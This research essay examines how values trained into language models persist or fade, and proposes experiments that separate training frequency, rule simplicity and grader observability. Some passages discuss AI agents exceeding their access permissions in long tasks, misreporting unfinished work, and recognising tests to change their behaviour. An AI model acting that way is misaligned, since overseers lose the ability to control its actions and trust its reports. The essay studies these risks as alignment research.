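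SFT also came first in every run, which may explain some of its apparent power. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a second round of SFT easily overwrote earlier opinions, which suggests that the method matters too. Bhatia and colleagues also report that Engels and colleagues, in a 2026 post, found the same pattern for safety in Google's Gemini models.

### Which trained values fade first

Later training can remove what an earlier stage instilled, as in the decline in neutral answers. Compassion for animals faded similarly under general instruction training. Neither result shows that one value is more durable than another, because making that comparison requires several values that start out equally strong.

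Starting strength matters because most tests report percentages. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in 99% of test conflicts and defends an unpopular minority in 70%, and later training divides the odds of each by 7.4. Refusal falls to 93% and defence of the minority to 24%. The second value appears to have weakened far more, although the training affected both equally. A value that developers push to 99% before release, as they might with refusal, will therefore tend to look lasting in these tests, whatever its content.

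The evidence so far is more informative about the later training than about the values, since RL for helpfulness did not erode compassion for animals as SFT did. One plausible explanation is that values fade when later examples reward responses that lack them. If so, hedged answers would disappear once graders prefer direct ones, and remarks about animal welfare would disappear once the examples are all short and practical. Refusal of dangerous requests would last longer, since few later examples contain such requests.

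On this account, a value's durability would also depend on how the model expresses it. If a model shows concern for animals by adding a paragraph to its answers, almost any later training example can discourage the habit. Most later training will not affect the habit of a model that shows the same concern only by declining to help with cruelty. The two models might do equally well on a test given before the later training.

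### Ten value dimensions in 106 models

Surveys of finished models cover far more systems than studies of checkpoints can. In the largest survey considered here, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. (They are not the team that studied risky financial advice.) They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people had answered in its latest round. They put each question in 625 backgrounds that varied economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy, which made about 150,000 queries per model.

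The researchers used the answers to calculate a score for each of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. These include power (status and control over others), stimulation (novelty and excitement), benevolence (care for people close by), universalism, tradition and conformity. They conclude that models have values of their own, and that these form a "highly concentrated, idealized value core" that does not reflect human diversity.

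The evidence for such a core is mixed. Part of the argument is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than accurate when they predicted which emoji went with a piece of text, but a model can repeat the same mistake about emoji without holding any value. Zhang and colleagues also report that most leading models resemble a human profile high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which describes only about 10.5% of survey respondents. In their detailed results for 22 models, this profile is the closest match for nine of the 12 closed models, six of which come from OpenAI, but for only one of the ten open models. OpenAI's models may share a core, but the 22 models as a group do not clearly have one.

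The researchers then tested how easily each value changes. Across the models, pressure from the backgrounds changed power, stimulation and hedonism the most, and left universalism and benevolence largely unaffected. They tested fine-tuning on only two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the size of the change in six of the ten scores, regardless of direction.

| Value | Llama, prompt | Llama, SFT | Qwen, prompt | Qwen, SFT |
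|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Power | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Benevolence | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Universalism | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

In the table, SFT changed the power score by 0.84 in both models, one of the largest effects in the study. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe power and tradition as deeply rooted, and say that the most deeply rooted values are completely immune to partial fine-tuning. They put power in the category that calls for training because training moved it much further than a prompt did. They also report that a targeted prompt raised Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85.

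Only tradition in the Qwen model met the paper's definition of a value that nothing short of further pretraining can change. SFT changed it by 0.227, which was below the threshold for an effective change. In these tests, even a change of 0.240 from a prompt did not count as effective, but the threshold seems to have been lower in a later validation, where a change of 0.215 did. By the later standard, SFT's change to tradition would have been effective. SFT changed conformity even less, by 0.17, but conformity did not meet the definition because a prompt could shift it.

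The validation also offers little support for the method's main promise of predicting which intervention will change a given value with the fewest resources. The method was right in 14 of 20 cases, while always predicting that a prompt would be enough would have been right in 17.

SFT changes the ten values in a similar order in the two models. The correlation between the rankings is about 0.73, and in both models stimulation changes most and conformity least. This may mean that some values are generally easier to train than others, but it may also come from how the researchers measured them. Every published change in stimulation is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the score depends on very few questions. Changing one or two answers can move such a score from one extreme to the other, while a score that averages many questions needs many more changed answers to move as far, even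 if the model holds that value no more firmly.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were mainly in English and that their survey questions were written for people. The option a model selects in a survey can also depend on the order of the options, as the experiments on political opinions showed.

### Values in the reasoning that are missing from the answer

A model may endorse a value in a survey and then ignore it when it gives advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each situation, the model first stated whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of explicit reasoning. OpenAI models identified which values appeared in the text and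 whether the text favoured them. Their labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 240.

The researchers scored how well the replies matched the stated values, on a scale where random labels score about 0.30. On 500 of the situations, four models scored between 0.40 and 0.50. Reasoning before replying lowered the score by about 0.04 in GPT-4o, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call this failure pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning looks principled but does not bring the reply closer to the model's stated values.

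The low scores exaggerate the mismatch because the measure gives equal weight to every label, including those a model rarely uses. Suppose a model's stated label for benevolence is "encourage" in 95 of 100 situations and "neutral" in the other five. Its replies encourage benevolence in 80 of the 95 and in all five of the others. The replies match the stated value 80% of the time, but the score is 0.44, or 0.30 if the unused "discourage" label counts as a zero. This may be why GPT-4o scored close to random on benevolence and self-direction, two of the values it endorsed most often. On a separate measure of distance, its direct replies differed from its stated values by only about a third of a step on average, on the three-step scale.

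When GPT-4o mentioned the values of stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning, it often left them out of its reply. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training leads models to favour socially acceptable considerations in the replies users see.

Observability would predict something similar, because if graders see only the final reply, training acts most directly on that reply, and a consideration that graders dislike could remain in the reasoning. But the study did not compare GPT-4o before and after post-training, and there are more ordinary explanations. Four steps of reasoning give a model many chances to mention a consideration, and a good adviser leaves out considerations that turn out not to matter. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague's fraud may not need to hear that keeping quiet could help their career.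 A value also counts as surviving whenever the reply mentions it, so security would count as surviving even in a reply that argues against it.

Having other models edit the text improved the match. Two rounds of editing the reply raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.58, while two rounds of editing its reasoning raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.44. A reply could therefore express the stated values. The model had the relevant concepts but did not consistently use them without the editing.

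### From short answers to long tasks

These studies of stated or enacted values all rely on short responses. Bhatia and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, Zhang and colleagues used survey options, and Rakshit and colleagues studied single pieces of advice. None tests whether a system stays within its authorised scope during hours of independent work, or honestly reports at the end which parts it failed to finish.

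Good results in conversation may not carry over to such tasks, even if the value itself is the same. Suppose a system respects the limits on its access on 99.9% of the occasions when it has a reason to exceed them. A test of 100 conversations, each with one such occasion, would probably find no violation. A task with 1,000 such occasions would have a 63% chance of at least one violation if the occasions were independent. They may not be, because a system that has found a way round a restriction can keep using it.

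Training also creates different pressures in conversation and in long agentic tasks. In conversation, exceeding its authority rarely helps a system, since it can only write a reply. But a coding agent may be unable to finish its task without a file it lacks permission to read, and training may have rewarded finished tasks many thousands of times. Unauthorised actions are also hard for graders to spot, because finding one may mean searching a long record of commands. If a value holds in conversation but fails in a long task, it could be because the value conflicts with other rewards, because graders cannot easily check it, or because training included too few examples in that setting.

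### Why a strong value does not reveal its origin

The same ambiguity affects every value in a finished model. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives great weight to security. Its pretraining text may have contained many warnings about danger. "Keep people safe" may have been a simple rule for a model that already had the concept of safety. Graders may have noticed a missing warning more readily than a missing remark about ambition, or the developer may have written thousands of training examples about safety. Any of these could produce the same survey answers, and several may have contributed.

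If the pretrained-only version of the model already shows the preference for security, post-training is not its main source. If the preference appears only in the finished model, post-training is the stage to examine, but comparing the two versions doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content or how graders scored them. Bhatia and colleagues could trace neutral stances to WildChat because they had the dataset, but WildChat differed from Alpaca in its topics, its size and the model that wrote the answers, as well as in how often those answers were neutral.

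Access to a developer's training data could even mislead an outside tester, because developers adjust the data in response to how the model behaves. Suppose a developer keeps adding examples of each value until the model upholds it in 90% of test conflicts. Courtesy takes 500 examples, and honesty about unfinished work takes 20,000. The tester would find the two values equally strong and might conclude that the number of examples makes no difference. If the developer ran out of time and released the model with honesty at 80%, honesty would be the weaker value despite having many more examples. Adding examples would then seem to weaken a value, when in fact the developer had added them because the value was hard to teach.

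## How the criteria could be tested against one another

Values that come up often in training also tend to be simple and easy to grade. Courtesy applies to almost every reply, a model can pick it up from a few stock phrases, and a grader notices at once when it is missing. Honesty about unfinished work comes up rarely, depends on what the model did, and may take a grader an hour to check. If a model learns courtesy first, frequency, simplicity and observability explain the result equally well.

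To separate the effects of frequency, simplicity and visibility, an experimenter has to set all three independently. Equalising frequency alone does not separate simplicity from visibility. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used equal numbers of preference pairs for each value, but only for the 49 values that public data covered well enough. These values could be unusually simple and visible, because people may seldom produce such data for values that are subtle or hard to judge.

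### Two experiments that varied frequency and simplicity

The closest precedent is *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, in which Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each training set, a grammatical rule always gave the right answer, and a cue, such as a past-tense verb, usually accompanied it. They varied the share of examples that had the cue but broke the rule, in seven steps from none to 50%, and looked for the lowest share at which a model followed the rule almost perfectly.

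Before this training, the researchers had measured how easily each model could learn to detect the rule and the cue. Across 20 pairings, the easier the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to detect than the cue, T5 followed the rule even if no training example separated the two.

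Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found much the same under reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2, a small early language model, for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it did not. The model learned the most easily detected feature without counterexamples to the cue, but for three harder features it needed them in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples. At 50%, few examples were left to show the hardest feature, and the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Training examples that count against a cue therefore do not always support the intended value.

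Neither experiment varied how well graders could see. Lovering and colleagues also caution that they did not show that ease of detection was the cause, because easily detected rules may differ in other ways. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither the feature nor the cue. This is common practice, but it hides part of the result if hard features make such failures more likely. A test of values should therefore report every run.

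### Measuring each criterion before training

An experimenter can vary frequency alone by replacing examples that bear on a value with neutral ones of similar length, which keeps the total the same. Only examples in which the value and its cue favour different responses should count towards the frequency. The experimenter should also control variety, because 4,000 examples usually cover more situations than 400. One way to do this is to write 400 situations for every value, then use ten differently worded versions of each for the frequent values.

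Frequency would fail as a predictor if a value shown in 1% of training examples and another shown in 10% reached the same strength at the same point in training. If they instead reached the same strength after the same number of relevant examples, frequency would matter only because a higher frequency supplies those examples sooner.

Simplicity is harder to measure. The length of a written description is easy to obtain but can mislead. Lovering and colleagues also trained small networks to detect patterns in lists of numbers. "The list begins with a repeated number" and "the first and last numbers match" are about equally long in English, but by the researchers' measure the second was more than twice as complex for the network.

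That measure comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). Voita and Titov point out that a probe's accuracy may barely distinguish a pretrained model from one with random weights, so they also measure the effort the probe needs. In one version, an imaginary sender transmits the correct labels in blocks. The probe trains on the blocks already sent and predicts the labels in the next one. The better its predictions, the fewer bits the sender needs.

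Suppose two probes for different features both reach 98% accuracy after 1,000 labels. The sender needs 220 bits in total for the probe that learns quickly and 510 for the one that learns slowly. The slower probe's feature is harder for this model to use.

The ranking of features is more trustworthy than the number of bits. For the feature of whether the first and last numbers match, Lovering and colleagues measured about 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, almost twice as many as sending every label directly would take, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes. The number of bits also depends on the model. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that linguistic features took fewer bits after more pretraining, with most of the reduction in the first 100 million words. Experimenters should therefore probe the same model they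 plan to train.

Another option is the size of the weight change. The experimenter trains a separate copy of the model on each value until all the copies follow their values equally often, then measures how far each copy's weights moved. This measure is the closest to what training has to accomplish, but it depends on the learning rate and training method, and it can be used for prediction only if the experimenter measures it on a smaller model or separate data. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues calculated weight changes for their values but compared only the directions.

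*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests a way to estimate how many separate features a set of values depends on. A researcher would collect comparisons between pairs of options and see when more comparisons stop improving predictions of people's choices. According to the essay, this should happen after roughly 150 comparisons if there are about ten features. The test would not show how complex each feature is.

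The probe seems the best of these measures because it is available before the main training, and Lovering and colleagues have linked it to what models learn. The experimenter should choose the measure in advance, because choosing among several afterwards would let simplicity explain almost any result. Simplicity would fail as a criterion if, with frequency and grading held equal, the model needed no more training examples to learn values for which the probe needed many more bits.

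To measure observability, an experimenter can show the same pairs of responses to ordinary graders and to fully informed graders, who have unlimited time and all the relevant facts. The experimenter can then measure how often the two groups agree on the pairs where the value and the cue conflict. Agreement across all pairs is less useful, because if conflicts make up 1% of them, graders who always follow the cue could still agree with the informed graders 99% of the time.

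Agreement among ordinary graders cannot replace this measurement of observability. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's judgements correlated more with one another than with whether the program was correct (0.49). Observability can also fall during training, as it did in that study, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement at several checkpoints. Observability would fail as a predictor if training on the two groups' judgements produced equally strong values even though the groups had often disagreed.

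### A design with eight invented values

One possible experiment uses invented values, so that pretraining cannot favour any of them. For example, a model might have to prefer whichever plan for an imaginary storehouse leaves fewer jars facing north. The version with exceptions reverses this preference for jars of salt and on market days. The cue is a mention of the harbour bell. In every relevant training pair, one plan follows the value and the other mentions the bell.

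The experimenter writes eight such values, each with its own cue and in both a short version and one with exceptions. A program simulates graders who notice which plan follows the value in 90% of conflicts in one condition and 40% in the other. When the simulated graders notice, they prefer that plan. Otherwise they prefer the plan with the cue, so the 40% condition rewards the cue more often than the value. The program selects the missed conflicts at random, so the model cannot learn to predict which ones the graders will miss.

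Two frequencies, two kinds of rule and two levels of grading make eight combinations, or cells. Each run uses DPO to train one model on all eight values, one per cell. Out of 40,000 pairs, a value at 10% gets 4,000 and a value at 1% gets 400. The eight values take up 17,600 pairs, and neutral pairs make up the rest. In the next run every value moves to the next cell, so after eight runs each value has been in every cell once. Each further set of eight runs should start from a new random order, because otherwise the same values would always be in neighbouring cells and could affect each other in the same way.

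Before training, the experimenter checks that the pretrained model follows each value in about half of the conflicts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, a 2023 paper, suggests another quick check, which is to prompt a model with examples that two features explain equally well and see which feature it uses. Any invented value that does much better or worse than the others against its cue needs rewriting. The experimenter can cancel smaller leanings by reversing each rule in half of the sets so that, for example, the model has to prefer more jars facing north.

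The experiment has three main measurements:

- **Speed.** This is the number of training steps until the model reaches half of its final adherence to the value, counted from where it started. It resembles drift time, and it can also track a decline. A value that rises only from 50% to 54% may get halfway very quickly, so the final level has to accompany it.
- **Adherence in new situations.** The jars might be in a ship's hold, or the model might move them itself with a simulated tool instead of giving advice.
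- **Adherence after later training.** Every model gets the same further training on unrelated instructions. For a fair comparison, the experimenter starts this training from the checkpoint at which each value first reached, say, 80%, and leaves out values that never did.

The table shows the order each criterion predicts for adherence at the end of the main training. The last column uses the idealised Bayesian learner from the earlier worked example, assuming that short rules are as simple as their cues and that exceptions add 20 bits. The order in that column stops changing after about 300 training pairs.

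| Frequency | Rule | Conflicts graders notice | Frequency alone | Simplicity alone | Observability alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Short | 90% | Top four | Top four | Top four | 1 |
| 10% | Exceptions | 90% | Top four | Bottom four | Top four | 2 |
| 1% | Short | 90% | Bottom four | Top four | Top four | 3 |
| 1% | Exceptions | 90% | Bottom four | Bottom four | Top four | 4 |
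| 1% | Short | 40% | Bottom four | Top four | Bottom four | 5 |
| 1% | Exceptions | 40% | Bottom four | Bottom four | Bottom four | 6 |
| 10% | Short | 40% | Top four | Top four | Bottom four | 7 |
| 10% | Exceptions | 40% | Top four | Bottom four | Bottom four | 8 |

The most informative value to test is the frequent, short one with poor graders. Frequency and simplicity each put it in the top four, but the combined account puts it seventh, below a rare value with exceptions. When graders notice only 40% of conflicts, adherence should fall as training continues, and it should fall faster for values at 10% frequency than for those at 1%. A model that exactly reproduced the graders' choices would end at 40% adherence, while the idealised learner would end near zero. If adherence instead rose in these cells, but more slowly than in the others, more data could overcome poor grading.

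Adding exceptions to a rule makes it more complex, but it also leaves fewer examples of each part of the rule. If a value appears in 1% of the training pairs and each of its two exceptions applies in a fifth of those, each exception appears in only 0.2% of the training pairs. A model that didn't learn the exceptions may have failed because they were too complex or because they were too rare. The experimenter should therefore score the main rule and each exception separately.

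### How many runs the experiment needs

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary by chance. Suppose a value's score in one run varies around its cell's average with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. To see whether frequency helps when graders are good, the experimenter compares the average score of two frequent values with that of two rare ones in each run. If the scores vary independently, this difference also has a standard deviation of 12 points.

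An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the 5% significance level requires roughly 7.85 × (12 ÷ δ)² + 2 runs.

| True difference | Runs needed | Rounded up to full sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 | 8 |
| 10 points | 14 | 16 |
| 5 points | 48 | 48 |

Testing whether frequency has a different effect under good and poor graders takes nearly twice as many runs for a difference of the same size, because it compares two effects that both vary. But the predicted difference is large, and a single set of eight would be enough if frequency raised adherence by 20 points under good graders and lowered it by 20 under poor ones. The 12-point figure is an assumption, and a pilot set would give a better estimate.

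These tests would not be expensive by current standards. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), a single rented graphics processor can fully fine-tune a model of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. By comparison, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' single-value experiments took 460 runs on much larger models.

### Repeating the test with real values

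An invented rule about jars is unrelated to anything a model learned about people, so the results might not carry over to honesty or kindness. With real values, an experimenter can still set the frequency and the grading, but not the simplicity. The best option is to choose values that the pretrained model already follows about equally often but that differ in how many bits a probe needs. If the starting levels differ, the generalisation score accounts for how much room each value had to improve.

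Some pairs of real rules would suit this test with little change, such as "say what is true" and "say what the user believes is true", a similarly simple pair from *What Values May an AI Learn?*. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same questions, giving the facts to the graders of only one copy. Any difference in honesty between the copies would then come from the grading.

Lovering and colleagues suggest testing whether simplicity is a cause by making a feature easier to detect before the main training. For honesty, one copy of a model could first practise labelling other people's statements as honest or dishonest, while another copy labelled them as formal or informal. Both would then get the same preference training. If the first copy became honest after fewer examples, ease of detection would be the likely reason, provided the labelling practice had not already made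 it more honest.

In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden also suggests comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and leaving out particular training examples to see how the results change. He would vary the model's role in both training and tests, so that it sometimes says what is right, sometimes gives advice and sometimes acts. Precise scenarios, with the pay-off to each party written out, would let researchers change one detail at a time. Varying the framing while keeping the content fixed would show whether the model responds to the framing or the content.

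He also proposes dilemmas that separate similar concepts, such as being nice, being cooperative and having integrity. A model that is only nice might hide a colleague's mistake, while one with integrity would report it. Current tests can miss such distinctions. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues left out 116 of their 2,145 pairs of values because the descriptions were so similar that it would be hard to write conflicts between the two values. Writing those conflicts may still be worthwhile, since a model could easily learn one value in place of the other.

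The same design could test Finnveden's conjecture that fine-tuning produces shallower values than larger changes to training. Researchers would teach one group of models a value by altering the pretraining data and another group by fine-tuning, until both followed it equally often in familiar situations. If he is right, the fine-tuned models would follow it less often than the others as the situations became stranger. To study spite, he suggests comparing models trained only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, with models also trained on cooperative games.

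Interest in such experiments seems to be growing. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 call for "Model Spec Science", the experimental study of the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. They suggest judging such a document partly by how well the trained model withstands later pressure.

### What could mislead

A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Finnveden raises this problem with his own last-resort proposal to train several models, evaluate them all and deploy the best. Tests of the invented values are especially easy to recognise, since few users ask about jars facing north. An experimenter can place the same conflict in an ordinary-looking task and in an obvious test, and see whether the model's adherence changes. Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might recognise both as tests.

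A judge from the same family as the trained model may share its biases. For example, both may be biased toward long or confident answers, and the judge may wrongly score those answers as honest. One of the main advantages of the invented values is that a program can check them exactly. For real values, the experimenter can use judges from several model families as well as people who have the facts, and include some cases with known answers to see which judges get them wrong.

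Success in new situations also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a misleading cue. *Think Twice* (2023) found that models trained directly on a new dataset to answer questions about a text still relied on misleading cues more than people did. In the storehouse experiment, some of the new situations should therefore keep the cue, some should remove it, and some should attach it to the plan that follows the value.

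The test after later training has a similar weakness. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in response length. Once they matched the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experiments on how long a value lasts should therefore match the later examples to the earlier ones in length and style.

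Finally, the results may change with scale. *Think Twice* found that larger models and more pretraining reduced reliance on cues in most cases. Stronger models may also generalise more broadly from bad examples. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said they are more prone to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. However, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that models from 7 to 32 billion parameters represented the similarities between values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84.

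The Pythia models would be well suited to testing for such changes, because their developers trained every size on the same text in the same sequence. If the order of the eight cells were the same at 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, it would be more reasonable to expect that order in a larger model. If two cells changed places, the experimenter could test the sizes in between to narrow down the size at which they switched.
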